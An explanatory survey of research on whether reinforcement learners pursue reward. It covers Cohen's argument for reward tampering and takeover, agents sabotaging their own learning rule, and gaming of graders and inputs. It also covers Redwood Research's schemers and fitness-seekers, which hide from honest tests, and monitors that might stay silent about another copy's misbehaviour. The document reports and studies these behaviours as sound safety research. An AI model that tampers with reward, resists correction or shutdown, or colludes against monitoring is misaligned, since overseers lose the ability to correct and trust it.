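Another critic pointed out that someone who enjoys video games doesn't want points that come from cheating. Such a player behaves like a reward maximiser only if "reward" means the score they would have had without cheating. The agent in Cohen's example has to treat the score as evidence about how to play, but it can do that without wanting the score, so this alone doesn't give it a reason to take over the scoreboard.

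Cohen has a more general reply to the claim that reward is not the optimization target. He doubts that an agent could earn far more reward than any person without trying to. He also thinks that saying an agent "just wants to win at chess" amounts to saying that it is convinced reward comes only from winning at chess. He prefers the second wording because it highlights how strongly the agent must favour that explanation of reward over every other. Turner would dispute that the two statements are equivalent, because he thinks an agent can want to win without having any theory of reward.

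The next three assumptions concern whether the agent would run the test. Cohen and his co-authors assume that it plans rationally under uncertainty and understands the value of information, that it does not consider the distal model far more plausible than the proximal one from the outset, and that experiments are cheap. A simple inequality shows how these fit together. Let q be the probability the agent gives to the proximal model, g the extra reward per step from tampering if that model is right, N the number of steps left, and c the cost of the test. Testing pays when

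q × g × N > c

Suppose the agent now earns 0.6 per step, tampering would raise this to 1, and the agent loses one step's reward by running the test. Then g is 0.4 and c is 0.6. If the agent assigns the proximal model a probability of 1 per cent, the test is worth running if more than 150 steps remain. If only five steps remain, the probability must exceed 30 per cent.

Cohen gives chess as a case where the assumption about plausibility fails. "I get reward when I win" is a far simpler explanation than one involving planet Earth and a computer that simulates a chess game. If the longer explanation takes 100 extra bits, AIXI's weighting makes it about 10³⁰ times less likely, and testing it is never worthwhile. A chess program would also struggle to run any experiment when it can only make legal moves. But Cohen thinks the longer explanation adds little complexity for an agent whose work already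 requires it to understand cameras and computers.

One of Cohen's interviewers suggested holding up the paper during training and telling the agent that those rewards don't count. Cohen answered that the agent could still believe its reward depends on what the camera sees, except when someone signals a false reward. Each such exception makes the proximal model somewhat more complicated, and he would like researchers to find out whether enough of them could rule it out.

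The argument also doesn't apply to short-sighted agents. If an agent cares only about its next five rewards, a test takes up much of that time. The assumption about rational planning fails for an agent that Cohen helped design. In *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (2020), he and Hutter describe an agent that judges each plan by the worst result that any sufficiently plausible model predicts. Suppose tampering earns 1 if reward comes from the camera but 0 if it comes from the operators' satisfaction, while ordinary work earns 0.6 either way. The pessimistic agent compares 0 with 0.6 and keeps working, without finding out which model is true. Cohen thinks that, without a deliberate effort of this kind, ordinary progress in reinforcement learning will probably produce agents that do test.

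The last two assumptions lead from tampering to catastrophe. The first is that, with enough kinds of action available, some way of gaining secure control of the reward probably exists and an advanced agent would probably find it. The second is that such an agent would probably beat less capable opponents, including people, who tried to stop it. Cohen argues that a small hack would not be enough, because if the agent merely set the reward value in its computer's memory, its operators would notice and shut it down, and it would lose all later reward. An agent maximizing reward over the next million years would use any available resources to cut the chance of interruption from one in a million to one in ten million.

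In an article for The Decoder, Cohen and his co-authors conclude that deploying a sufficiently advanced reinforcement learner would probably be incompatible with humanity's survival. One objection is that taking over the world is very hard and other AI systems might prevent it. Cohen answers that those systems would also try to control their own rewards, so the most advanced system could offer them maximal reward for not interfering.

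Herd sees the need for security differently. He expects an agent to plan for a long time before wireheading, and thinks its other motives, perhaps including concern for people, would influence its behaviour along the way. Cohen's idealised agent has no other motives. Cohen's argument is much stronger as an account of what such an agent would do than as a forecast about a trained network, which may have several motives.

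### The dispute over AlphaZero

Cohen's reasoning implies that a chess program has no reason to tamper with its reward. AlphaZero can still serve as a test of the simpler claim that planners pursue reward, because it is a real and very strong planner. Its search scores a position by the actual result if the game is over and by its network's estimate otherwise.

Turner denies that AlphaZero optimises reward. Training taught the network to judge how good positions are, and the search looks for moves that lead to positions the network rates highly. The network might give high ratings to winning, capturing pieces or, as Turner puts it, "something stranger". He makes an exception for agents that search directly for reward, but he thinks it doesn't cover AlphaZero because AlphaZero still played extremely well without its search. This suggests to him that the network accounts for most of its skill.

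Gwern replies that the search converges on the true reward. Given enough time, it would reach the end of every line of play and use the actual results, so errors in the network's estimates would no longer matter. He regards the network as a cache, a store of earlier results that saves the program from calculating them again. Adding a cache doesn't change what a program calculates. On this view, AlphaZero's strength without search is not evidence against his position, since the network learned much of its skill from earlier searches.

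Suppose a game-playing program can capture a piece or make a quiet move, and a win counts as 1 and a loss as 0. Its network rates the capture 0.7 and the quiet move 0.6, but with best play the capture loses and the quiet move wins. If the program searches only one move ahead, it relies on the network's ratings and takes the capture, but if it searches to the end of the game, it compares the final results of 0 and 1 and makes the quiet move.

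Real searches fall in between. Monte Carlo tree search averages the results of its simulations. Suppose a fraction f of these simulations reach the end of the game with best play, and the rest stop at the network's estimate. The capture then scores 0.7 × (1 − f), and the quiet move scores 0.6 × (1 − f) + f.

| Share of simulations that reach the end | Score of the capture | Score of the quiet move | Program chooses |
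|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.70 | 0.60 | capture |
| 5% | 0.665 | 0.62 | capture |
| 10% | 0.63 | 0.64 | quiet move |
| 50% | 0.35 | 0.80 | quiet move |
| 100% | 0 | 1 | quiet move |

The choice changes when f passes one eleventh, or about 9 per cent, so a fairly small share of real results can outweigh a small error in the network. For a larger error, such as rating the capture 0.9 and the quiet move 0.1, f would have to exceed 44 per cent.

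In the opening of a game of Go, hardly any simulation reaches the end, so the network's estimates decide the move. Training can still correct them. If the program takes the capture and loses, an update that moves the estimate halfway to the result lowers it from 0.7 to 0.35, and next time the program makes the quiet move. This is what Gwern means when he says that the system corrects its errors eventually. But the program must first reach the position, or one similar enough for the network to generalise from. In positions unlike any it has met, an error can persist until a search happens to go deep enough.

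Part of the disagreement is therefore factual, about how far the search reaches in practice and how many of the network's errors survive training in situations that matter. The rest is about the meaning of "optimise". If a program captures the piece today but would make the quiet move given ten times as long to think, Gwern would call it a reward optimiser that made a mistake, because he judges a system by what its choices tend toward as search and training continue. Turner would say that the program is acting on its learned estimates, because he judges it by the computation that produces its present choice. Both can accept every row of the table. Turner agrees that a search all the way to the end optimises reward, and he has suggested that he and Gwern may simply be using the phrase differently.

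Gwern's best evidence is that Go and chess programs using this kind of search would give up pieces or territory when ahead to make victory safer, and take large risks when behind. Their reward depended only on winning, not on the margin, and they didn't hold on to captures or territory for their own sake. This counts against the idea that the programs had learned to pursue a crude substitute for reward, such as capturing pieces. But reward and winning always coincide in these games, so the evidence can't distinguish a program that pursues reward from one that pursues winning, which Turner also counts as something that merely accompanied reward.

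Programmers could distinguish a program that searches to the end of the game from one that relies on its network by changing the rules so that a loss counts as 1 and a win as 0, without retraining the network. The first program would immediately play to lose, while the second would keep playing to win until further training changed its estimates. AlphaZero would probably behave like the first near the end of a game and like the second in the opening.

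Gwern's argument about convergence is also weaker outside board games. AlphaZero has the exact rules, so deeper search brings it closer to the true result. When an agent learns its model from experience, deeper search brings it closer only to the reward the model predicts and doesn't correct the model's errors.

### The stamp collectors

AlphaZero's designers built planning into it. Another exchange was about whether training would favour programs that plan if nobody built planning in. The example was 100 programs that learn to collect stamps. Every 10 days, gradient descent updates each program. Every 50 days, the 50 best-performing programs replace the other 50.

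A commenter argued that this would not produce a stamp maximiser, only a program that repeats the kinds of behaviour that led to stamps in the past. Gwern answered that such a program would lose to one that looks ahead, because it would keep making predictable losses until updates or selection caught up.

The commenter allowed that explicit planning might still come out on top, but only under three conditions:

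- The planner's model is accurate enough that the plans it rates highest really are among the best.
- Nothing in the environment exploits errors in its estimates.
- No policy that is easier to find achieves more with the same computing power without planning.

The commenter doubted that all three conditions would hold outside toy problems, and thought the accuracy condition failed even in Go, where researchers had found ways to exploit the errors of KataGo, a strong program similar to AlphaZero.

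Gwern thinks errors in the model usually matter little, because most environments limit how much an agent can exploit them. An agent in a two-armed maze, for instance, can only go left or right. Overestimates can even help by encouraging the agent to explore. This reply works better for a small maze than for an open-ended task. Suppose one plan is worth 10 and every other plan is worth 5, but the model has a 1 per cent chance of overrating each of the others at 15. With one other plan, the planner chooses wrongly 1 per cent of the time, but with 1,000 it almost certainly picks an overrated plan.

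Gwern responds that learning without a model gives no protection against exploitation, and that model-free programs tend to be more vulnerable to it than planners. If so, the KataGo results are no reason to expect model-free policies to win.

Gwern dismisses the condition about easier policies as irrelevant wherever planning is useful, and adds that the earlier discussion had set no limit on computing power. He also does not accept that model-free learning takes fewer resources, since policy-gradient methods need a great deal of experience, and AlphaZero and MuZero outperform every model-free Go program he knows of. But the computation needed to run a trained policy matters too. Gwern observes elsewhere that planning takes a lot of computation and rules of thumb take little, so developers often train a fast model-free policy to copy a slow planner. He also notes that chess endgame databases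 play perfectly from stored results. Pressure for high reward with little computation could therefore favour planning while a task is new and remove it once the best responses are known.

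## The view that a planner pursues its learned values

Every planner needs a way to rank the futures it predicts. Gwern and Cohen have in mind a planner that ranks them by predicted reward. Steven Byrnes is an AI safety researcher who expects powerful AI to learn somewhat as the human brain does. In *Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading*, he argues that a planner will rank futures by whatever its past rewards taught it to value, which will usually be something other than reward.

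The agent Byrnes describes learns a model of the world, including itself, and learns to predict both its next reward and its long-run return. It then takes the actions with the best predicted results. Engineers write these parts into the program, so the agent certainly plans. But it cannot look up the reward for a situation it has only imagined. It learns the reward for a situation by receiving it, much as people find out whether they will enjoy a film a second time by watching it again. AlphaZero's search can sometimes reach the end of a game and use the true result, but this agent's search always ends in an estimate.

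The robot from the earlier example can earn 10 by binning trash in five steps or by pressing its reward button in one. If it has binned plenty of trash and never pressed the button, its value function assigns 10 to binned trash and 0 to a press. Over the next 100 steps it expects 200 from collecting trash and nothing from pressing, so it collects trash. In Byrnes's design, the robot's world model may include the fact that a press would send reward to its learning algorithm, but the value function ranks the plans. If the robot then presses the button once by accident, a learning rate of 0.5 raises the value of a press to 5. It now expects 500 from a hundred presses, so it heads for the button.

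Gwern's planner does not need such an accident, because its model already predicts the button's reward. He and Byrnes therefore disagree about how a learned reward prediction generalises to a source of reward that the agent understands but has never tried. Byrnes expects the agent to predict reward only from the kinds of thing that have produced reward before. Whether he is right depends on how the reward model generalises, and a model that used everything the agent knew about its own training might predict the button's reward correctly.

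### An agent and its editor

Byrnes pictures the whole system as an agent with desires and a "little demon", the learning rule, that edits them. He uses "desire" for anything in the agent's computation that makes it choose one available option over another, whether a wish to get out of debt or a craving for a cigarette. If the agent rates an outcome at 10 and the reward turns out to be −5, the rule lowers the rating to shrink the gap. The rule doesn't understand the world or why the reward came, so it makes a crude adjustment, such as changing the value of whatever the agent was thinking about at the time.

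The agent and its editor together form a system that maximises reward, because the edits keep pulling the agent's desires towards whatever produces reward. The agent by itself pursues what it desires. Because the edits are crude, those desires may be inconsistent, and the agent may find the same plan attractive or unattractive depending on how it thinks about it.

A capable agent may also form desires about the editor. Byrnes says he wouldn't mind coming to prefer strawberry ice cream to chocolate, but would mind very much if some process in his brain gradually made him stop loving his children. He expects the agent to sabotage its editor as soon as it can, to protect its present aims. Turner's robot left its reward button alone for the same reason. The agent could instead come to value being edited, which is part of what researchers call corrigibility, a willingness to accept correction.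 Byrnes suspects that designers would need tools for reading the agent's internal concepts before they could reward that attitude precisely enough.

### Why reward itself may gain little value

Once the world model includes the agent's own reward signal, the editor can attach value to that concept as it can to any other. Byrnes distinguishes a weak wireheading drive, where the agent wants more reward, other things being equal, from a strong one, where it cares about nothing else. If pleasure is roughly the brain's reward, which he doubts is quite right, almost everyone has the weak drive and almost nobody has the strong one. He expects much the same of AI systems that learn this way, because food, friendship and everything else that goes with reward also receive credit.

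He gives two main reasons why the reward signal might receive only a small share of the credit. One is that if the learning rule credits whatever came slightly before an unexpected reward, the reward signal arrives too late to receive much.

He calls the other "finders keepers". Once something predicts a reward accurately, no error remains for the editor to correct, so a later predictor of the same reward gains no value. A child learns that eating candy is good, and later learns that candy produces certain signals in the brain. That knowledge doesn't make the child want the signals. In a similar effect that psychologists call blocking, an animal that already expects food after a tone learns little about a light that later accompanies the tone.

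A simple learning rule reproduces the effect. Let the robot estimate its reward as w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, where x₁ is 1 when trash is in the bin and x₂ is 1 when the robot registers that reward is coming. After each reward R, the rule changes each weight by

Δwᵢ = η × (R − w₁x₁ − w₂x₂) × xᵢ

If both signals are active from the start and R is 10, the weights grow together and settle at 5 each. If the robot learns about trash first, w₁ reaches 10, the error falls to zero, and w₂ stays at 0 however often the second signal appears. If the second signal first appears when w₁ has reached 8, the two weights split the remaining error and end at 9 and 1.

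Blocking gives this protection only while the older predictor stays accurate. If a grader gives a reward of 12 for trash under the rug and the robot expects 10, the prediction error of 2 can increase the value of thoughts about the grader's reward. Blocking also doesn't help much with an agent that understands reward before training starts, because both signals are active from the beginning.

Byrnes also mentions that learning may favour simple functions of what the agent senses over abstract concepts. This would make the agent less likely to value an abstract idea such as "the number in my reward register", but more likely to value the reward signal if designers gave it that number as an input. He suggests that designers might find the concept of reward in the agent's world model and fix its value at neutral, though he has no method for doing so.

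### The drug and the wire

Byrnes's evidence that a planner can understand a source of reward without wanting it comes mostly from people. Many people refuse a highly addictive drug because they don't want to become addicted. Byrnes argues that their reward function would give reward for taking the drug, but their value function marks taking it as bad, and the value function determines their choice. Some recovering addicts also take naltrexone or disulfiram, which change how the drug or alcohol will affect them. Byrnes describes this as people editing their own reward function to match their values.

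The example doesn't cleanly separate the two views, because someone who refuses heroin may also foresee illness and poverty. A planner that added up predicted reward over a lifetime could refuse it too. A better test would use a drug with no later harms except a change in what the person wants.

A commenter asked Byrnes whether a cleverer agent would come to care about things ever closer to the reward itself. In the commenter's example, a very simple agent trained with a reward button on the wall might enjoy videos of someone pressing it, a better agent would care about the real button, and an even better one would notice the wire behind it. Byrnes answered that videos bring no reward, so an agent that keeps learning would soon lose interest in them. It would probably want people to press the button, and would seize it if it could. But it would not necessarily break open the wall and short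 the wire, even if it knew all about wiring. If it did, its values would change and it would want to do it again. Byrnes agreed that wireheading is an attractor in this sense, but said that whether the agent first tries it depends on the values it already has.

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) gives understanding a larger role, arguing that a simple learner may merely associate reward with doing what people ask, while a smarter one would see that it could get the maximum reward at every step by changing the memory location that holds its reward. The smarter learner would then try to secure control of its reward, as in Cohen's argument. The argument is explicitly about an agent motivated by reward, so it doesn't settle Byrnes's question of whether learning about the memory location would give an agent the motive to change it.

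### Why Byrnes still expects danger

Byrnes doesn't find this picture reassuring. In *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2025), he criticises a proposal by David Silver, who worked on AlphaGo, and Richard Sutton. In their preprint *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, they expect future agents to learn mainly from their own experience, with rewards based on measurements of the world. The reward might depend on heart rate, sleep and steps taken for a user who wants to get fitter, or on exam results for a user learning Spanish. A neural network would choose and combine the measurements, and user feedback would adjust its choices.

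Byrnes agrees that such agents could become very powerful, but thinks they could exploit every version of the reward. An agent could raise the step count by attaching the user's tracker to a paint shaker, or by forcing the user to exercise and preventing anyone from switching the agent off. It could bribe whoever runs the Spanish exam. Silver has suggested that a system that responded to human distress would change course as soon as its paper clips began to upset people. Byrnes replies that the system could also earn more reward by altering people so that they showed less distress. Adjusting the reward function doesn't help if every available one leads to bad behaviour.

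These agents never stop learning, so he can reason from what would maximise the reward even though he claims that planners don't pursue it. If the agent overrates a plan, it tries the plan, receives less reward than it expected and lowers the plan's value. If it stumbles on an ingenious way to earn reward, it assigns that a higher value. People found ice cream and video games in this way, though neither existed when the human reward function evolved. The agent's values therefore move towards the reward as programmed, including its flaws, for everything it is willing to try.

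Byrnes names two exceptions. The agent may take an irreversible action, such as copying itself to another computer or editing its reward function, and then correction comes too late. It may also deliberately avoid some situations, as people avoid drugs, and so never learn how much reward those situations would have given. In both cases its learned values can differ from the reward indefinitely. Byrnes doesn't think the danger depends on whether the agent reasons explicitly about reward, since an agent that values a high step count for its own sake has the same reason to restrain the user.

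Developers can currently correct an agent's bad behaviour by switching it off, changing its reward or training environment, and starting again. Byrnes expects this to work, and to produce impressive and profitable systems, until an agent plans well enough to treat the developers' intervention as an obstacle. He makes a partial exception for language models, which inherit much of their behaviour from human text. Language models learn to produce sentences like those they read, whereas if an agent of the kind Silver and Sutton propose watched someone queue for ice cream, it would learn only that queuing gets ice cream.

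One critic replied that reward hacking would also hold back capabilities. If agents learned to write papers that only looked good, progress would stall until researchers solved the problem, and the solution might help with safety. Byrnes thinks developers could avoid this stall by giving a person a reward button and telling them to press it only when they are sure the agent has succeeded. An agent told to earn a billion dollars would receive no reward until the money was in the bank. He compares this to controlling someone by supplying an addictive drug, and expects it to work until the agent can take the button. He thinks it would also fail for AI safety research, where wrong arguments often convince people. The critic thought checking such work was much easier than producing it, and so was more hopeful about using AI for it.

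Another commenter suggested Silver might answer that his sketch is incomplete, but that developers will have time to improve it before AI systems can do anything catastrophic. Byrnes objected that nobody yet knows whether the problem has a solution. A third commenter thought Byrnes had paid too little attention to goal misgeneralisation. This commenter argued that while an agent's values are forming, it can't yet force people to give it good feedback, so it might instead learn a complicated substitute for reward that leads to strange behaviour in unfamiliar situations. Byrnes answered that continued learning would usually correct such a substitute, apart from his two exceptions. The commenter replied that reward and human feedback could not correct some choices, such as what kinds of minds to create in the far future. Byrnes agreed that no reward function for judging behaviour could be relied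 on all the way to superintelligence.

Restricting an agent to short-term goals would remove part of the danger. *MONA* (2025) describes a training method that rewards each action for its immediate result and for how much an overseer approves of where it seems likely to lead. According to the paper's theorem, the agent then has no incentive to control later states or rewards, although it can still gain by misleading the overseer about the present action. Byrnes finds the method too limiting because he thinks truly general AI will probably need to pursue long-term goals.

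### Judging plans by the present reward function

*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) works out mathematically when a planner has a reason to change its reward function. It uses the example of a grid where an agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. The designers want diamonds, but the reward function starts with the wrong settings, +1 for each rock and −1 for each diamond. Stepping on the user's square corrects both settings, and stepping on either of two other squares flips one of them.

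Suppose there are two rocks and one diamond, and enough time to move all three. A standard agent adds up the rewards it will actually receive, so it flips the diamond setting from −1 to +1, delivers everything and receives 3 per step. Now suppose the agent scores its plans with the reward function it has when it plans. Delivering everything scores 2 − 1 = 1, even if the setting is flipped before delivery, and delivering only the rocks scores 2, so the agent gains nothing by flipping the setting.

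The standard agent maximises Σ R(Sₜ; Θₜ), where Sₜ is the state at time t and Θₜ the settings of the reward function at that time. The other agent, planning at time k, maximises Σ R(Sₜ; Θₖ). Everitt and colleagues call this second method current-reward-function optimisation and trace the idea to Jürgen Schmidhuber's work on programs that can rewrite their own code. Bill Hibbard's *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) proves similarly that an agent won't modify its utility function if it evaluates changes by its present one and makes only those that are strict improvements.

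A causal diagram shows why the incentive to change the reward function disappears. Arrows run from the agent's first action to the next state and to the next settings of the reward function, and from both to the next reward. The action can therefore raise the reward by improving the state or by changing the settings. An agent can have a reason to influence something only if it lies on a path of arrows from one of the agent's actions to a reward. When the agent plans with its present settings, the reward depends on those settings, which no later action can alter, and no arrow runs directly from the future settings to the reward.

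Future settings of the reward function can still indirectly affect the reward the agent gets under the present settings, because they determine what the agent will do next. The first action affects the future settings, which affect the second action, and that action leads to a state that is rewarded under the present settings. An agent that takes this into account has a reason to keep its reward function as it is, even if the function is wrong. An agent that plans as though it would keep its present aims, whatever happens to the settings, has no such reason. Everitt and colleagues work out what the best policy for each agent would do in the grid, and add an agent that tries to learn the designers' intention from the user.

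| Agent | What it does |
|---|---|
| Standard agent | Sets both rewards to +1 and collects rocks and diamonds |
| Uses present settings and allows for later changes | Avoids the user and the switches, and collects rocks |
| Uses present settings and ignores later changes | Neither avoids the user nor uses the switches, and collects diamonds |
| Tries to learn the intended goal | Visits the user as soon as possible, then collects diamonds |

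The agent that avoids the user behaves as Byrnes expects his agent to behave towards its editor. An agent that ignores later changes to its reward function is easier to correct, but it leaves the function open to accidental damage. The agent that learns from the user plans for corrections and welcomes them, but it might interrogate the user forcefully to get information sooner. It also relies on the designers' assumptions about how the user's behaviour reveals what they want.

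These results depend on conditions that may fail outside the grid. The reward function must not affect the world except through the agent's choices. If other agents can inspect it, for example, an agent might change its reward function to show them that it will cooperate. The diagrams can also rule out an incentive but can't establish that one exists. The agents in the theory have an explicit reward function that they can apply to imagined futures, while Byrnes's agent has only the estimates it has learned. Everitt and colleagues set aside the question of what a trained network comes to pursue.

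### Corrupting what the reward function sees

An agent that protects its reward function may still corrupt the function's inputs. If a cleaning robot put a photograph of a clean floor over its lens, like the paper in front of Cohen's camera, its current reward function would give it a high score. In the diagram, a path runs from the action through the camera image to the reward, and planning with the current settings does not remove that path.

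*Clarifying wireheading terminology* separates this input tampering from changing the reward function, and reserves "wireheading" for changing the signal that reaches the learning algorithm. Under these definitions, using the AIXIjs tile that alters the agent's sensors is input tampering. Input tampering is possible because the reward function receives information about only part of the world, so it can't distinguish a clean floor from a photograph of one.

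Hibbard's remedy is to calculate utility from the agent's model of the world instead of its raw observations. A robot that did this and valued a clean floor could predict that the photograph would leave the trash where it was. Everitt and colleagues treat input tampering as a separate problem with its own design principles. They conclude that combining these with the principles for protecting the reward function can remove the incentives to tamper with either the inputs or the reward function.

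In the discussion under *Clarifying wireheading terminology*, one commenter claimed that an agent that judges plans by its current model of value would avoid all these forms of tampering, because breaking its cameras or altering its rewards would leave more trash on the floor. Another replied that this depends on what the agent values. For example, a value function built from the language model GPT-3 might give a high rating to typing a command that promised to make the agent feel amazingly good.

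### Screening experiences before learning from them

Even when an agent plans with its present values, reward can still change those values afterwards. The robot that hits its button by accident still learns from the press. *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski, 2026) adds a check in which the agent judges each surprising experience by its current values before learning from it.

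The program keeps a learned reward model and a value function. If a new reward is close to what the reward model predicted, the program stores the experience for training as usual. If it isn't, the program copies the agent twice and trains both copies for the same number of steps, one with the new experience and one without. It then simulates the behaviour of each copy from the same starting points and scores it by

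Σ γᵗ R(sₜ, aₜ) + γⁿ Q(sₙ, aₙ)

where the sum covers the first n steps, R is the reward model, and Q is the value function, both held fixed during the comparison. The program accepts the experience if the copy trained on it scores at least as high as the other. Otherwise it discards the experience and restarts the trip.

One test, Box Moving, rewards the agent for moving a box up, but it also has a cell that gives a spurious reward of 5 and encourages the agent to move the box down. When the agent first receives this reward, the copy trained on that experience learns to return to the cell. The reward model doesn't yet predict any reward there, so this copy scores lower and the program rejects the experience. In a version where collecting the 5 doesn't interfere with moving the box up, the program accepts every experience and learns the best policy.

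If the scores are always within ε of the true return under the intended goal, the program rejects any experience that would make the forecast policy worse by more than 2ε. With an error of at most 3 points, for instance, it can't accept a loss greater than 6. The guarantee applies to one experience at a time, so smaller losses could add up. Nobody can measure ε directly, because that would require the intended reward, which the agent lacks.

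Opryshko and colleagues tested the method in four grid worlds, including a version of rocks and diamonds, and in three simulated robot tasks. In one robot task, an arm received a bonus of 50 for holding its tip in a small region for 15 steps, as if pressing a hidden button. They compared the method with the same learner without the check, an "Oracle" trained on the true reward, and a policy that stopped learning after a safe initial period. Over ten runs per task, the learners without the check exploited the false rewards, while those with it finished with true performance comparable to the Oracle's on all seven tasks.

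Another comparison suggests that the check accounts for only part of this success. The researchers froze the reward model after the safe period and let the agent learn from the model's predictions without applying the check. This agent matched the Oracle on five of the seven tasks. The check made a clear difference in Absent Supervisor, where a shortcut carries a penalty only when a supervisor is present, though the designers never want the agent to use it. Without the check, nine of ten runs did worse than the worst Oracle run. In most of the other tasks, freezing a reward model learned before the false reward became available was enough.

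The method therefore depends on the safe period. In the grid worlds, the researchers made cheating impossible during initial training, and in the robot tasks they relied on random movements being unlikely to lead to cheating. In Box Moving, 300 steps of initial training protected every run, but without any initial training the method did no better than an unprotected learner. If the agent already values the wrong thing, the check lets it keep pursuing that thing and may also reject experiences that would correct its values.

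The method is also sensitive to unfamiliar surroundings. Detection became less consistent when the number of supervisors increased from one to ten, a purely visual change. Scoring used the environment's true dynamics in nearly every test, although a learned model worked in Box Moving. The extra forecasts slowed training on the robot tasks by a factor of 1.8 to 4.2.

Tomato Watering, another of the grid worlds, shows the problem of corrupted inputs. The agent earns reward for watered tomatoes, but stepping on a bucket makes every cell look like a watered tomato. The check worked only when the researchers gave it a model that tracked the real tomatoes.

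## The view that training favours any motive that earns reward

Byrnes and Everitt reason about planners whose parts engineers can label. A large language model has no labelled value function, and several motives could produce the same answer. In December 2025, Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, proposed predicting a model's motives from how training selects among them. In their behavioural selection model, a pattern of thought gains influence during training to the extent that it causes behaviour that gets the pattern selected.

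Such a pattern can be a desire, a habit or a way of reasoning. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, Mallen's later restatement, places its possible effects on a causal graph. Roughly, an action in training leads to a reward, the reward affects which patterns training reinforces, and those patterns influence what the AI does in deployment, when people use it for real work. That influence can have further effects, such as long-term power. A pattern can do well in training by aiming at almost any point along this chain.

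Suppose a coding model can pass its tests by writing the expected answers into the program. It might do this because it wants reward, or because it wants to be the pattern that ends up in deployment. Mallen calls both kinds of model "fitness-seekers". A "schemer" would do it because deployment gives it power to pursue some long-term aim. A "kludge" is a collection of narrower habits, such as copying the expected answers whenever the tests are visible and flattering users who ask for an opinion. All of these models behave the same way in training if they are perfectly adapted to it. Mallen therefore agrees with Turner that selecting for reward doesn't by itself favour wanting reward, but he thinks wanting reward is one of the likely results.

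A motive to do what the designers intended also earns high reward wherever the grader rewards the intended behaviour, but it earns less where the grader rewards something else more, such as hiding trash under the rug. Developers can shrink this disadvantage with inoculation prompting, which means telling the model during training that it may exploit the grader. A model motivated to follow instructions can then exploit the grader and earn the full reward too.

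### What decides between equally successful motives

Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, analyse a model that behaves as a mixture of fixed policies. Policy i produces a share wᵢ of the answers and earns an average reward rᵢ. Each share is proportional to e^θᵢ, where θᵢ is an adjustable parameter. If training follows the average policy gradient, then

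dθᵢ/dt = wᵢ × (rᵢ − R̄)

where R̄ is the average reward over the whole mixture. They prove that any policy earning less than the highest reward eventually fades away. They also prove that if two policies tie for the highest reward, the one that starts out more common keeps gaining on the other.

For example, suppose a model fails 90 per cent of its tasks at first. In 6 per cent of attempts it succeeds because it wants to help, and in 4 per cent because it wants reward. Success earns 1 and failure 0. The equation gives these shares as training proceeds:

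| Success rate | Share that wants to help | Share that wants reward |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 6% | 4% |
| 90% | 73% | 17% |
| 99% | 91% | 8% |

The more common motive produces more of the successes, so it receives more of each update. If the starting shares were reversed, the desire for reward would become dominant instead, and the success rate would be the same throughout.

This result depends on how the parameters control the shares. If equal rewards increased both shares by the same percentage, the ratio would stay at 3 to 2. *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics*, from the research group Geodesic, lists this dependence as an open question. When Geodesic simulated training on small random samples of attempts, runs that started with two equally common and equally rewarded actions ended with different mixtures, depending on which action happened to come up early.

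A favourable start gives less protection when a bad motive earns more. In another of Geodesic's simulations, honest work earns 0.8 because the model can solve only 80 per cent of the tasks, while a hack always earns 1. If the hack is rare at first, the model learns honest work, but with enough further training it switches to the hack. The starting mixture determines how long the honest behaviour lasts.

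Barzdukas and colleagues tested the idea of selection on Gemma 3 1B, a small language model from Google. They trained it on a mixture of two characters, Alice and Bob, who answer the same multiple-choice questions. Alice answers correctly when a question is labelled "Distribution: A" and refuses when it is labelled "Distribution: B". Bob does the reverse. After training on 1,500 example answers, the model played each character about half the time.

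The researchers then applied reinforcement learning using only questions labelled A, and rewarded correct answers regardless of the name. The model came to answer as Alice almost every time. Its accuracy on A rose from 40 to 63 per cent, and its accuracy on B fell from 40 per cent to zero. It still had the ability to answer B questions, since they differed from A questions only in their label. Training on B instead led the model to answer as Bob. Three other models, the largest with 27 billion parameters, showed the same pattern.

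A more elaborate version of the experiment labelled tasks with years. Training on tasks from 2025 improved the model's performance on those tasks, but it still did badly on tasks from 2026 and 2027, and further training on 2026 didn't help with 2027. Under proposals to keep correcting a model while people use it, each correction might likewise teach the model only about the period it covers. But the researchers deliberately built these policies into the model, so the experiment shows that selection can work this way, but not that ordinary language models contain such distinct policies.

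### Fitness-seekers

Mallen thinks some motives are more likely than others to arise in the first place, for reasons he calls "implicit priors" in Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* (January 2026). A single goal that applies to every task may have an advantage over a collection of habits, since training can reinforce it in more situations. Fitness-seekers and schemers both have such a goal. But a schemer also has to remember that scoring well is only a means to another goal, and check whether it is still the best means. If the model never uses that extra reasoning during training, it may gradually lose it and become a fitness-seeker.

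Reward-seeking is the best-known kind of fitness-seeking. The usual reward-seeker wants a high reward for the whole episode, defined by Mallen as the set of actions that share a reward. A "return-on-the-action seeker" cares only about the return that reinforces its current action. The two behave identically when a language model receives one score at the end of a task, as is standard. They can behave differently when developers score steps separately, as in MONA. Mallen suggests that the narrower motive might be safer, because taking over the world in a single action would be nearly impossible and the model would have less reason to cooperate with itself across actions.

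A "deployment influence-seeker" wants to be the pattern that does the work in deployment, and will give up reward to do so. Developers could try to distinguish it from a reward-seeker with what Mallen calls an honest test, in which they truthfully offer the model control of its own training process inside an isolated computer and see whether it sets its reward to the maximum. The model can work out that the developers may withdraw it if it misbehaves.

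| Motive | Why it scores well in training | Likely response to an honest test it believes |
|---|---|---|
| Reward on the episode | It wants the score | Sets its reward to the maximum |
| Influence in deployment | A good score helps it get deployed | Behaves well to avoid removal |
| A long-term aim | Deployment gives it power | Behaves well to avoid removal |
| Local habits | The habits fit the training tasks | Depends on which habits the test triggers |

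If a reward-seeker suspects that the developers will interrupt it and train the behaviour away, it has no reason to reveal itself. Training against the test makes this worse, because the model can learn to disbelieve the offer. Redwood Research warns that developers who keep removing the motives they notice may end up with influence-seekers or schemers, which have reason to stay hidden.

Reward-seekers and influence-seekers may also behave differently when developers use one copy of a model to monitor another. A reward-seeking monitor has little reason to hide the other copy's misbehaviour, since reporting it may earn reward and the other copy's success earns the monitor nothing. An influence-seeking monitor might stay silent if it expects developers to withdraw every copy of the model after a report.

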